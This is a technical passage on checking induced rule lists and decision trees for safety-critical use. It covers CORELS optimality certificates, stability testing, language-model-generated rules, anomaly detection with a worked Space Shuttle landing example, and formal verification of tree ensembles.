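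Monotone trees build in expert knowledge. A pump alarm is monotone in temperature if raising the temperature, with everything else unchanged, can never switch it off. *Semi-supervised Clustering with Two Types of Background Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes hard monotone models, which never violate such a constraint, from soft ones, which only try to limit violations. An assessor will want the hard kind, although even a hard monotone alarm can sound too late. *Talking Trees* (2025) prompted the language model GPT-5 to build monotone trees and measured how often they broke the constraint. The measurement was necessary because a prompt cannot guarantee that the trees will be monotone.

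*Automated Creation of Expert Systems with the InteKRator Toolbox* (Apeldoorn and Panholzer, 2021) describes a learner that produces general rules followed by exceptions. The general rules are enough to get the gist, but a safety reviewer has to read all the exceptions too, because they are likely to include the rare and dangerous cases.

### What a certificate of optimality proves

The learner of Angelino and colleagues, CORELS, is unusual because it can prove that no better rule list exists, in a precise and rather narrow sense. It scores a list *d* by

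$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where ℓ is the fraction of training examples the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules before the final default, and λ is a penalty for length. With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the examples to pay for itself.

CORELS begins with an empty list and extends it one rule at a time. A longer list can't undo the mistakes its earlier rules have made, because the first matching rule always decides. Those mistakes plus the length penalty therefore give a lower bound on the score of every extension. If the bound is no better than the best complete list so far, the program discards the whole family without examining it. It stops when it has examined or discarded everything. On the Broward County data it produced this list:

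- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
- If aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
- If there are more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

The certificate proves that no list built from the same set of candidate conditions has a lower *R* on the same training examples. It doesn't cover thresholds left out of the candidate set or guarantee accuracy on new cases. Mean test accuracy here was 66.5%, about the same as the 66.0% of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 questions. Angelino and colleagues state that their models are not causal and don't include the costs of different errors.

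The length penalty is the most serious drawback for safety. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must classify at least a fraction λ of the examples, where λ is the penalty per rule. Suppose λ is 0.01 and 60 examples out of 10,000 show a dangerous fault. A rule that caught all 60 would reduce the error by 0.006 but add a penalty of 0.01, so the optimal list omits it. Unless another rule happens to catch them, the list misses all 60 faults, yet it can still be 99.4% accurate and have a valid certificate of optimality.

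A smaller λ would allow the rule to be included, but the search would take longer. On a set of New York police stops with 46 candidate conditions, CORELS took 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04, 70 seconds at 0.01 and about 27 minutes at 0.0025. Angelino and colleagues mention that CORELS could weight the two kinds of error differently, though they didn't implement this. Alternatively, an engineer can write a rule for the known fault and put it first.

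Other lists may also score almost as well as the best one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every list whose score is near the optimum. That collection may be more useful to an assessor than the best list alone. The developer can choose the list with the fewest hazardous errors, and if the lists give different decisions for some situation, the examples don't determine what to do there.

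### Splitting the problem into modules

Structured induction, Michie's remedy for unreadable trees, also makes a large problem easier to check. WILLARD, the thunderstorm-forecasting system, had thirty modules with one decision rule each, arranged in a hierarchy averaging four levels deep. It used about 140 examples, an average of fewer than five per module.

A single table that covered only 140 of nine million possible situations would be hopelessly incomplete. Splitting the problem into modules greatly reduces the number of cases. A module that tests three attributes with three values each has 27 possible cases, which a forecaster can go through in a few minutes. Thirty modules of that size would have 810 cases altogether.

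The saving depends on dividing the problem correctly. An upper module receives only the conclusions of the modules below it. If one outputs "moderate moisture" and another "moderate wind", the upper module cannot detect any danger that depends on the exact figures. Reviewers can approve all thirty modules and miss this, so they also need tests of the whole system, with cases chosen to stress the boundaries between modules.

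The division normally comes from an expert. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe an attempt to automate part of it with CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton that invents intermediate concepts. In one session a user entered two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The user rejected CIGOL's first rule, which was based on the files the kings occupied. CIGOL then grouped the pairs of ranks, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, into a new relation, which the user named "adjacent" when prompted. This attribute relates two values instead of testing each separately, and Expert-Ease lacked an attribute of this kind on Bloomfield's plane.

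Michie and Hayes-Michie took the user to be correct by definition, and argued that no incorrect rule could enter the program because the user approved every step. Their versions that accepted every suggestion automatically usually let in incorrect generalizations.

### Inducing again on resampled data

A developer who has chosen a learner should find out how much its rules depend on the particular examples used. Bloomfield observed that one extra example could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different tree. In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney describes factory engineers who used induced trees to find the causes of low yield. They believed the causes were fairly constant, so they lost confidence in the trees when each batch of data gave a radically different one, even when the trees predicted well.

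Turney's way of measuring stability has four steps:

1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Induce a rule base from each half.
3. Generate random combinations of attribute values and count how often the two rule bases give the same decision.
4. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

With 10,000 random combinations, the standard deviation of the agreement between two particular rule bases is at most half a percentage point. The number of splits matters more, because the standard deviation of the average agreement can be as high as 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of splits, which is 16 percentage points for ten splits and five for a hundred.

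Turney used random combinations instead of recorded cases because they can reveal disagreements that rarely appear in the records. Suppose hot bearings nearly always vibrate. If one tree tests temperature and another tests vibration, they will agree on almost every recorded case. They will disagree about a hot bearing with no vibration, which is what the data would look like if the vibration sensor had failed. For a safety case, the random combinations should come from the operational domain. The developer should also separately examine disagreements where one of the two decisions would be hazardous, because an overall agreement of 98% could include total disagreement about a rare fault.

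Another question is whether the text of the rules stays the same when the data changes. Turney distrusted comparisons of text because two trees can look quite different and be logically equivalent. But reviewers approve text, and if a threshold moves from 83.5 to 78 when the data changes, any reason an expert found for it is weakly supported. To measure such changes, *Approximation Trees* (2018) counts how many distinct trees appear in 100 repetitions, *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) finds the best matching between the paths of two trees, and Narteni compares rules both by their wording and by how much their regions overlap.

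When restricted to age and prior offences, CORELS found the same rule list in all ten rounds of cross-validation. But any two of those rounds share eight-ninths of their training data, so this is an easier test of stability than Turney's, which uses separate halves. Even a perfectly stable rule base can be wrong if the oracle makes the same mistake throughout the file.

### Rules proposed by language models

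Since 2025 researchers have also asked large language models to write the rules. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) gave two models one prompt each and the training portion of a 303-patient dataset. The rules from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 80.3% accurate and those from GPT-4o 70.5%, while an ordinary decision tree reached 86.9%. More elaborate methods do better. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), which uses a language model to help build trees from a few examples, reports the highest average accuracy among single-tree methods on data with many attributes.

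In the printed heart-disease rules, GPT-4o's list predicts "no disease" for some patients because they get angina during exercise, and for others because of a marked change in their heart trace. Both are warning signs of heart disease, so somebody has probably swapped the codes for ill and healthy, as seems to have happened with the soybean stems. The published scores are also inconsistent. The paper describes a single test set, but the scores for the ordinary learners imply that it has 29 positive patients, while those for the language models' rules imply 33.

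The number of hazardous errors depends on how the codes are read. Taken at face value, GPT-4o's rules missed 13 of 33 ill patients and Claude's missed 3. If the codes are swapped, GPT-4o's missed 5 of 28 and Claude's missed 9, which makes GPT-4o's rules the safer set. Accuracy is the same either way. Readers can find this problem only because Alaswad and colleagues printed the rules.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limit the language model in their system, AgentScore, to proposing rules from summary statistics, without seeing individual patients. A fixed program discards rules that predict poorly or duplicate others, and a second language model rejects any that make no clinical sense. The remaining rules form a short checklist with one point per rule. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. AgentScore's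 average AUROC over eight tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a language model working without the checks and 0.73 for an ordinary decision tree. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing the proposals against data.

AgentScore's method of setting the alarm threshold is less suitable for safety work. It maximizes Youden's J, which is the share of positive cases caught plus the share of negative cases cleared, minus one. A threshold that misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 30% of healthy ones has a J of 0.60. One that misses 25% and wrongly flags 14% has a J of 0.61, so the method would choose it. A developer who has set a maximum tolerable miss rate should first rule out the thresholds that exceed it, then choose the remaining one with the fewest false alarms.

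Xu and colleagues have the model write its rules as a short computer program and revise them in response to errors. In an example on critical-care patients, the first version correctly identified about 95% of positive cases but only about 15% of negative ones. By version nine, the two rates were better balanced. The system keeps each accepted version with the model's explanation of the change, which is a fuller record than ID3 produced.

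A language model can attach a fluent medical explanation to a threshold that just happened to fit the data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks don't cover every path through the program or establish whether the medical rationale is correct. The derivation is still opaque unless somebody tests the explanation, but the explanation gives a specialist a definite claim to investigate, which the 83.5-degree alarm did not.

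Keeping test data secret is also harder. The heart-disease file has been public for decades, so a language model's training data may have included the test patients' records and diagnoses. Xu and colleagues used a private hospital dataset and a restricted-access dataset partly to avoid this.

### Records that make a derivation repeatable

The record for an ordinary learner should contain the example file, the settings, the random seed, the learner's version, the meaning and units of every code, the oracle behind each label, and a list of corrections and excluded cases. Developers should also keep the runs they rejected, because a rule base picked from two hundred attempts is more likely to look good by luck than one picked from two.

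Language models need further entries. Alaswad and colleagues recorded the model names, the prompt and the original replies, and converted the rules to code unchanged. But they left the settings at their defaults, and a general name such as "gpt-4o" doesn't identify a fixed version. Asking again might produce different rules, and the provider may eventually withdraw the model. The developer should therefore archive the replies as source material and make sure an assessor can repeat every later step, from the conversion into code to the final test, without the model.

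## Checking the rules for gaps, conflicts and redundancy

Once a learner has produced a rule base, a program can search it for signs of possible errors before anyone runs a test case. The methods date from the 1980s, when people wrote most rule bases by hand and kept adding rules until nobody could remember them all. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorts these signs into four kinds of anomaly and compares five programs that detect them.

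### The four anomalies

A rule is redundant if removing it would leave every final decision the same. In a pump alarm, "if the bearing is hot and vibrating, sound the alarm" adds nothing to "if the bearing is hot, sound the alarm". A rule is also redundant if its conditions can never hold together, or if nothing uses its conclusion. A typing error can leave a conclusion unused. For example, a rule that concludes PROFESOR, with an S missing, has no effect on rules that test for PROFESSOR.

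Preece and colleagues call a conflict "ambivalence", meaning that a possible situation leads to two incompatible decisions. For example, one rule might sound the alarm when a pump's bearing is hot, while another keeps it silent when the shaft turns slowly. A pump with a hot bearing and a slow shaft then gets both decisions.

Rules are circular when they form a loop, with each rule's conclusion satisfying a condition of the next. For example, one rule might infer that anyone with a degree is a graduate, and another that any graduate has a degree. Some programs that apply such rules will loop forever.

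A gap, or deficiency, is a possible situation for which the rules reach no final decision. Preece and colleagues illustrate it with four rules that use three facts about a person: whether they are a member of the university, whether they are enrolled and whether they have a bachelor's degree. These facts have eight combinations, two of which are impossible because only members can enrol. The rules leave three of the other six undecided, including that of a member who is not enrolled and has no degree, such as a caretaker.

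Someone has to list the impossible combinations for the checking program, and in safety-critical work this list needs care. A developer might declare that a pump's bearing can't be getting hotter while its shaft is stationary. The program would then accept a rule base with no decision for that combination, although a broken speed sensor could produce those readings.

### How a program finds them

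The oldest of the five programs, the Rule Checker Program, came from Stanford in 1982. Its developers used it on ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The program puts the rules in a table with one row per rule and one column per attribute, and a dash where a rule ignores an attribute. It finds duplicates and some conflicts by comparing every pair of rows, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* rules. To find gaps, it goes through every combination of attribute values and reports those that no row covers.

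The early comparisons were narrow. The Stanford program reported a conflict only if one rule's conditions included all of the other's. CHECK, which Lockheed developed a few years later, required the conditions to be identical. Both would miss the conflict over the hot, slow pump, since one rule tests only temperature and the other only speed. CHECK added a search for loops. It records which rules' conclusions appear in other rules' conditions, then looks for a chain of rules that leads back to its start.

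KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, also finds conflicts that arise through chains of rules. It computes the smallest sets of input facts that lead to each conclusion, and reports a conflict if the facts behind two incompatible conclusions can be true together. In one example, the rules classify an enrolled university member as a student and a member who teaches as staff, and the designer has declared that nobody can be both. KB-Reducer reports a conflict because an enrolled member who teaches would be both. EVA, a later Lockheed system, checks for redundancy by removing a rule and trying to prove its conclusion from the rest.

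More thorough checks take longer. Finding loops, unusable rules and attribute values that no rule mentions takes time proportional to the number of rules. Comparing pairs of rules takes time that grows with the square of that number, and following every chain can take exponential time. KB-Reducer took ten hours to check 570 rules on a 1980s workstation. It makes sense to run the faster checks first, because otherwise a single conflicting pair at the end of several chains would appear as several conflicts.

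COVER, Preece and colleagues' own program, shortens the search for gaps by combining only attributes that existing rules connect and by trying small combinations first. Once it finds a gap, it can skip every more detailed version of that gap. For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 attributes, each with three values, it generated about 11,000 of the 2.4 × 10²³ possible combinations. However, COVER may miss a gap that depends on two attributes no rule connects, and safety reviewers want to find such forgotten interactions.

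Reporting gaps in the shortest form can also mislead. The paper demonstrates COVER on three rules. An enrolled person without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate, a person with the degree who is not enrolled is staff, and a person with the degree who teaches is a professor. The paper lists "does not teach" as a gap, but the first rule covers enrolled people without a degree whether or not they teach. Across all eight combinations of the three conditions, the only people who do not teach and are not covered by any rule are those who are neither enrolled nor have a degree, whom the paper lists separately, and those who are enrolled and have a degree, who are ordinary graduate students. An engineer who believed the report and wrote one rule for everybody who does not teach would create conflicts with the first two rules.

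Today a developer can avoid such shortcuts for any rule base with a few million combinations, because an ordinary computer can try them all. The number of combinations can be finite even with numerical attributes. For example, if the rules compare temperature only with 78 and 85 degrees, only three temperature bands matter.

### Why an anomaly does not prove an error

*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) describes an anomaly as a potential error that may turn out to be intended. Designers sometimes include a redundant rule to save the computer a long chain of inference. They may also put a general rule after a specific one as a default. Preece and colleagues think a checker should still warn about the default, because it works only if the computer applies the rules in the expected order.

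Even when an anomaly does come from an error, it may not be clear where the error is. For example, the shorter of the two alarm rules for a hot bearing may be missing a condition that limits it to bearings that are also short of oil. Deleting the longer rule, which is the obvious repair, would then remove the correct rule and keep the faulty one. In the university example, the error may be in the declaration rather than the rules, since some students do teach.

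An induced rule has no author who can resolve a gap, conflict or redundancy, so the developer has to look up the examples behind it. If two induced rules conflict over hot, slow pumps, some examples may be mislabelled, or none may cover hot, slow pumps.

Finding no anomalies proves little about safety either. If every temperature threshold in a pump alarm is ten degrees too high, the bearings can burn out even though the rules have none of the four anomalies.

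### Which anomalies a decision tree can have

Preece and colleagues wrote about rule sets, in which any rule may apply at any time and one rule's conclusion can be another's condition. Induced rules often form a tree or an ordered list, and this structure prevents some anomalies and hides others.

| Anomaly | Rule set | Ordered rule list | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Duplicate rules, or rules that follow from others | A rule that earlier rules prevent from ever applying | Unnecessary conditions or tests within paths |
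| Conflict | Possible wherever two rules overlap | Hidden, because the first matching rule decides | Impossible, because each situation follows one path |
| Circularity | Possible if rules use each other's conclusions | Impossible if the rules test only the original attributes | Impossible if the tree tests only the original attributes |
| Gap | Possible | Hidden by the final default | Hidden by the leaves |

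Splitting a problem into linked modules can reintroduce circularity, because one module might need a conclusion from a second module that itself depends on the first. A developer can check for loops in a few minutes by drawing the links between modules.

In an ordered list, moving a rule can change decisions even if its wording stays the same. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of overlapping rules with different conclusions and check that, in each overlap, the rule that should take precedence comes first.

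### Fifteen cases for landing the Space Shuttle

The shuttle-landing rules make a good exercise because the whole problem is small enough to check by hand. *Space Shuttle Autolanding Domain* (1988), the description that accompanies the public data, attributes the cases to a NASA design team under Roger Burke. The team used the program RuleMaster to induce comprehensible rules for deciding when to prefer automatic landing to manual control.

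The six attributes are whether visibility is adequate, whether the craft's positioning is stable, the size of an error (XL, LX, MM or SS), the error's sign (pp for positive, nn for negative), the wind's direction (head or tail) and the wind's strength (four levels). This gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 256 possible situations. The file has only fifteen cases, but most contain "don't care" entries, shown here as "any", so one case can cover many situations.

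| Case | Visible | Stable | Error | Sign | Wind | Strength | Landing | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | any | any | any | any | any | automatic | 128 |
| 2 | yes | no | any | any | any | any | manual | 64 |
| 3 | yes | yes | LX | any | any | any | manual | 16 |
| 4 | yes | yes | XL | any | any | any | manual | 16 |
| 5 | yes | yes | MM | nn | tail | any | manual | 4 |
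| 6 | yes | any | any | any | any | Out of range | manual | 32 |
| 7, 8, 9 | yes | yes | SS | any | any | Low, Medium, Strong | automatic | 12 |
| 10, 11 | yes | yes | MM | pp | head | Low, Medium | automatic | 2 |
| 12, 13, 15 | yes | yes | MM | pp | tail | Low, Medium, Strong | automatic | 3 |
| 14 | yes | yes | MM | pp | head | Strong | manual | 1 |

Most of the rules' coverage comes from the "don't care" entries. Case 1 alone decides 128 situations, half of the total, including those in which the craft is unstable and the wind is out of range. A reviewer should ask whether the expert who entered "don't care" considered all 128 and found that the decision never changes, or did not think about the other attributes.

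Software can also misread these entries. The original description states that the file has no missing values, only "don't care" values. OpenML's *shuttle-landing-control* (2014), a copy on a site for sharing datasets, counts all 26 of them as missing. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Shuttle Landing Control* (1988) page says that the dataset has no missing values but marks five of its six attributes as having some. If a program fills missing entries with the most common value, case 1 covers one situation instead of 128.

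Two cases conflict if they overlap but have different decisions. They overlap unless they require different values of the same attribute. Of the 105 pairs among the fifteen cases, 54 have different decisions, and none of those 54 overlap, so there are no conflicts. The only overlaps involve case 6, which shares 16 situations with case 2, four each with cases 3 and 4, and one with case 5. All five of these cases have the decision "manual".

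The numbers in the last column add up to 278. Subtracting the 25 situations that the table counts twice leaves 253, three short of 256. In all three missing situations, the runway is visible, the craft is stable, the error is MM with a negative sign, and there is a headwind. They differ only in wind strength, which is Low, Medium or Strong.

A check for missing values would not find this gap, because every value of every attribute appears somewhere in the table. Preece and colleagues describe no other gap check for CHECK and EVA. Finding the gap requires trying the combinations of values, as the Stanford program does.

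### Redundant conditions in the tree

Expanding the fifteen cases into 253 separate situations and applying ID3's information gain gives this tree:

- If the runway is not visible, land automatically.
- If it is visible and the error is XL or LX, land manually.
- If it is visible and the error is SS:
  - if unstable, land manually;
  - if stable, land automatically unless the wind is out of range.
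- If it is visible and the error is MM:
  - if unstable, land manually;
  - if stable and the sign is negative, land manually;
  - if stable and the sign is positive, land automatically in a Low or Medium wind, manually if the wind is out of range, and in a Strong wind automatically with a tailwind but manually with a headwind.

The tree has eight tests and fifteen leaves, counting each value of an attribute as a separate branch. Written as rules, the fifteen paths contain 58 conditions. Sixteen of these conditions are redundant, meaning the tree gives the same decision without them, and twelve of the fifteen rules contain at least one.

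One path, for instance, ends in a manual landing when the runway is visible, the error is MM, the craft is stable, the sign is positive and the wind is out of range. Three of these five conditions are unnecessary, because a visible runway and an out-of-range wind lead to a manual landing anywhere in the tree, as already given in case 6. The extra conditions appear only because the learner had to test those attributes first to separate other situations.

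Redundant conditions don't make the decisions wrong, but they can mislead a reviewer. Someone reading the long rule may wonder why a positive error matters when the wind is out of range, or may think the rule covers one special case when the same decision applies to 32 situations. In a simpler case, a path first requires a temperature above 80 and later one above 85, which makes the first condition redundant.

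A developer can find these conditions by removing one at a time from a rule and checking whether the tree still gives the same decision everywhere the shorter rule applies. Rules shortened this way may overlap but can't conflict, because each agrees with the tree. Some learners instead remove conditions when the shorter rule still does well on the examples. This can create conflicts, so the developer has to compare the pairs of rules again.

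One of the sixteen concerns a Strong headwind with error MM. The tree's output there is a manual landing whatever the sign of the error, so the condition "positive" is redundant. But half of the evidence for this is missing, because no case in the file covers a stable craft with a negative error in a Strong headwind. The condition is redundant only because the tree also outputs a manual landing for this missing combination.

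### How a tree hides a gap

The three missing situations all fall in the branch where the runway is visible, the error is MM and the craft is stable. Thirteen of the sixteen situations there have known decisions, five automatic and eight manual, which gives an entropy of 0.961 bits. The next test could be any of the remaining attributes:

| Next test | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Sign of the error | 0.374 |
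| Strength of the wind | 0.325 |
| Direction of the wind | 0.0005 |

ID3 splits on the sign. All five known situations with a negative sign call for a manual landing, so the program makes that branch a manual leaf. The three missing situations fall into the same leaf, so the shuttle lands manually in those too.

Suppose the tree next tests the wind's direction and then, for a headwind, its strength. The only known situation with a Low headwind has a positive error, and its decision is automatic, so the Low leaf becomes automatic. The same happens for Medium, while Strong and out-of-range winds are manual. For a tailwind, the tree tests the sign of the error and then, if it is positive, the wind's strength. This second tree also classifies all 253 known situations correctly, but in the gap it assigns automatic landing to Low and Medium headwinds.

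| Missing situation | Tree that tests the sign next | Tree that tests wind direction, then strength |
|---|---|---|
| Low headwind | manual | automatic |
| Medium headwind | manual | automatic |
| Strong headwind | manual | manual |

ID3 would not grow the second tree from this file, because wind direction has almost no information gain. Other learners might, particularly ensemble methods that choose each test from a random subset of the attributes. The first tree needs eight tests and the second needs nine, so a preference for simplicity favours manual landing, but a difference of one test is weak support for a decision about landing a spacecraft.

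In experiments by Murphy and Pazzani (1994), the smaller of two decision trees was more likely to be the more accurate, but the very smallest trees often had a higher average error than slightly larger ones. *Exploring the Decision Forest* describes how they generated every tree that fitted a set of training examples. One problem had five yes-or-no attributes, which gave 32 possible situations, and they used twenty of these for training. The smallest tree that could represent the correct rule had eight tests. On average, 377 trees of that size fitted the twenty training examples, but only about 18 of them were also right on the other twelve.

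None of the usual signs reveals the shuttle gap. Both trees score 100% on the known situations and have a decision at every leaf, and every leaf contains at least one known situation. A learner that creates a branch with no examples could flag it, though many give it the most common decision nearby. Here the learner has filled the gap by extending a neighbouring decision, and the finished tree doesn't show which decisions an expert made and which the learner inferred.

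The shuttle data has become an example of this. R Documentation's *Space Shuttle Autolander Problem*, which describes a copy supplied with the statistics software R, treats the 253 situations as a training set and the other three as test conditions. In that copy, all three have the decision "noauto", or manual, and the documentation does not explain where those decisions came from. An example in R Documentation's *predict.tree* grows a tree from the 253 and uses it to predict the "3 missing cases". This is harmless as a statistics exercise, but in a safety assessment those three decisions would need an expert more than any others.

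So the developer should look for gaps in the file of examples, by comparing it with every combination of attribute values in the operational domain. Most files don't have "don't care" entries, so the list of uncovered combinations will be far longer than three. If it is too long to review, the developer can start with combinations where different trees that fit the examples disagree. But agreement between trees doesn't guarantee that the examples support their decision. Both shuttle trees choose manual landing in a Strong headwind, although the file has no decision for that situation.

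### What to do about a gap

The best remedy is usually to ask the expert. For the shuttle, one question covers all three situations: with the runway visible, the craft stable, an MM error with a negative sign and a headwind, at what wind strengths should it land automatically? The expert should answer before seeing the tree's decision, which might sway them, and should give a reason. If manual landing is right because of the negative sign, the reason supports the first tree's whole branch, but if it is right because of the headwind, the tree may be correct there by luck.

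When no expert can answer, the developer can add a default, which must be safe in that particular gap. Manual landing is plausible here because the crew can see the runway, but it would be a poor default for the whole rule base, which prescribes automatic landing whenever the runway is not visible. For the pump alarm, the default might be to call an operator. The developer should write the default as a separate rule and place it before the tree, so that inducing the tree again can't remove it.

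The remaining option is to narrow the operational domain to exclude the gap. This works less well for a shuttle than for a pump, because a shuttle still has to land when conditions fall outside the domain. The instructions therefore have to specify who makes the decision in that situation, and the system has to detect the situation in time to hand the decision over.

The developer has to run the checks again after any remedy. If the expert chooses manual landing at all three strengths, the first tree already gives the right decisions. If the expert chooses automatic landing for Low and Medium, the tree is wrong in two situations and ID3 has to build a new one. With the new decisions included, the information gain in that branch is 0.38 bits for wind strength and 0.11 for the sign. ID3 therefore tests the strength first, and the reviewers have to read the changed branch.

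## Proving that the rules cannot break a safety requirement

A rule base with no gaps or conflicts can still give dangerous decisions. If engineers can state a safety requirement exactly, such as "always shut the boiler down above pressure 90", a program can either prove that the rules meet it for every possible input or find an input for which they don't. The requirement only has to cover dangerous behaviour, as the trim limits do for AALPS's loading plans.

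### One box per leaf

Suppose a learner has produced a tree for a boiler whose temperature can read from 0 to 400 degrees and whose pressure can read from 0 to 120 bar. The tree has five leaves:

- If the temperature is below 250 and the pressure below 95, keep running.
- If the temperature is below 250 and the pressure 95 or more, shut down.
- If the temperature is at least 250 but below 320 and the pressure below 70, keep running.
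- If the temperature is 320 or more and the pressure below 70, shut down.
- If the temperature is 250 or more and the pressure 70 or more, shut down.

On a chart with temperature along the bottom and pressure up the side, each test in the tree is a straight line parallel to an axis. The lines divide the chart into five rectangles, one per leaf, which cover it without overlapping. With three attributes the rectangles become boxes, and with more they can't be drawn, but a program can still store each one as a lower and upper limit for each attribute. Every input in a box gets the same decision, so the program has to check each box only once.

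For this requirement, it takes the part of each box that lies above 90 bar and looks up the decision there:

| Temperature | Pressure | Decision | Part of the box above 90 bar | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 250 | 0 to under 95 | run | pressure over 90 and under 95 | broken |
| 0 to under 250 | 95 to 120 | shut down | all of it | met |
| 250 to under 320 | 0 to under 70 | run | none | met |
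| 320 to 400 | 0 to under 70 | shut down | none | met |
| 250 to 400 | 70 to 120 | shut down | pressure over 90 | met |

The first leaf breaks the requirement because it keeps the boiler running when the temperature is below 250 and the pressure is above 90 but below 95. No other inputs break the requirement.

Testing on recorded cases could easily miss this. Many learners put a threshold halfway between two neighbouring examples. If the cold boilers in the file ran at up to 90 bar and operators shut them down at 100, such a learner sets the threshold at 95, and no example falls in the faulty range. The developer can lower the threshold to 90 or put a handwritten rule for high pressure in front of the tree, and run the check again.

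The work of checking a decision tree against a safety requirement grows in proportion to the number of leaves, and nobody has to understand the tree. A computer would check Quinlan's baffling 177-node chess tree in a fraction of a second.

Some requirements, such as monotonicity, compare two inputs. The boiler tree happens to be monotone, since raising either reading never cancels a shutdown. To prove this, a program has to compare the leaves' boxes in pairs, and five leaves make ten pairs.

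### Why ensembles are harder

An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so its decision depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Two trees with five leaves each have 25 combinations of leaves, and ten such trees have nearly ten million. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) gives the upper limit on the number of combinations as 2 to the power *d* × *B*, where *d* is the depth of the trees and *B* is their number. For 25 trees of depth ten, the limit is about 10⁷⁵.

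Many combinations of leaves are impossible. If a leaf in one tree requires *x* to be at most 0, and a leaf in another requires *x* to be over 5, no input can reach both. The difficulty is finding the possible combinations without listing all the impossible ones.

There is also a theoretical obstacle. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a small change to a given input can alter an ensemble's decision. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found one. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is also NP-hard to decide whether changing only chosen attributes can alter the decision, for trees at least three tests deep. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree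 Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to trees with a single test each.

The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into an ensemble of trees. The puzzle is to decide whether some of a set of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 12. Each number gets a yes-or-no attribute and a tree that outputs the number for yes and 0 for no. One more tree tests a final attribute and outputs −12.5 for no and −11.5 for yes. The ensemble raises an alarm if the total of these outputs is positive. If the chosen numbers add up to 11 or less, the total is negative whatever the final attribute is, and if they add up to 13 or more, it is always positive. The final attribute changes the result only when the chosen numbers add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do, because it then moves the total from −0.5 to +0.5. A method that could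 always decide quickly whether the final attribute can change the result would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and an ensemble trained on real data may be much easier to check. Most research since 2016 has been about how large an ensemble a program can check in practice.

### VoTE and the impossible combinations

Törnblom, an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE, the Verifier of Tree Ensembles. The program follows the first tree to a leaf and keeps that leaf's box. It then follows the second tree using only the inputs in that box, which shrinks the box, and continues through the remaining trees. If the box becomes empty, VoTE drops that combination of leaves and every longer one that begins with it. At each split it tries the smaller part first, because a small box is likely to become empty sooner.

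In their first case study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani studied models that used six inputs to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. They checked whether each model would still decide each test case correctly if noise changed any or all of the inputs by up to 0.05. Most inputs were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Correct despite any such noise | Time for the whole test set |
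|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 20 | 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |
| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 seconds |
| Random forest | 20 | 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 seconds |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 seconds |

Boosted trees are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, while the trees of a random forest are trained separately on random parts of the data. The largest forest was 94.5% accurate, but a small disturbance could have produced a wrong answer in about two-thirds of the test cases it got right. Training on extra copies of the data with noise added made the models up to 10.5 percentage points more robust. It also made the trees fuller, which increased the time needed to check the largest forest to almost 15 hours.

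The second case study, on handwritten digits, had 784 inputs, one per pixel. The trees rarely tested the same pixels, so few combinations were impossible. When the trees were ten tests deep, VoTE could list every combination for four trees, but with five it had not finished after 72 hours. It could still prove robustness when the noise stayed within a five-by-five-pixel window.

Results like these also cover only the neighbourhoods of the test cases. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) give the example of a small tree that is robust on 70% of one test set and 40% of another, although both sets represent the same data. They instead analyse the tree itself to identify the regions where no small disturbance can change its decision. The requirement about pressure 90 avoids this problem because it applies to the whole operational domain.

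### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Another approach is to translate the ensemble into a logical formula. In *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model*, Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019) wrote one "if these tests hold, the tree outputs this value" statement per leaf, plus an equation that combines the trees' outputs. They added a statement that the requirement is broken and gave the whole formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample, an input for which the rules break the requirement. If it proves that none exist, the rules meet the requirement.

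The Hitachi team tried this on a model of house prices with seven inputs and 100 trees of depth three. The solver took about a second to prove that the model would never price a house at 10 million or more. The solver also found counterexamples to two other requirements, that every price should be above 50,000 and that a house with a very large living room should be priced at 500,000 or more.

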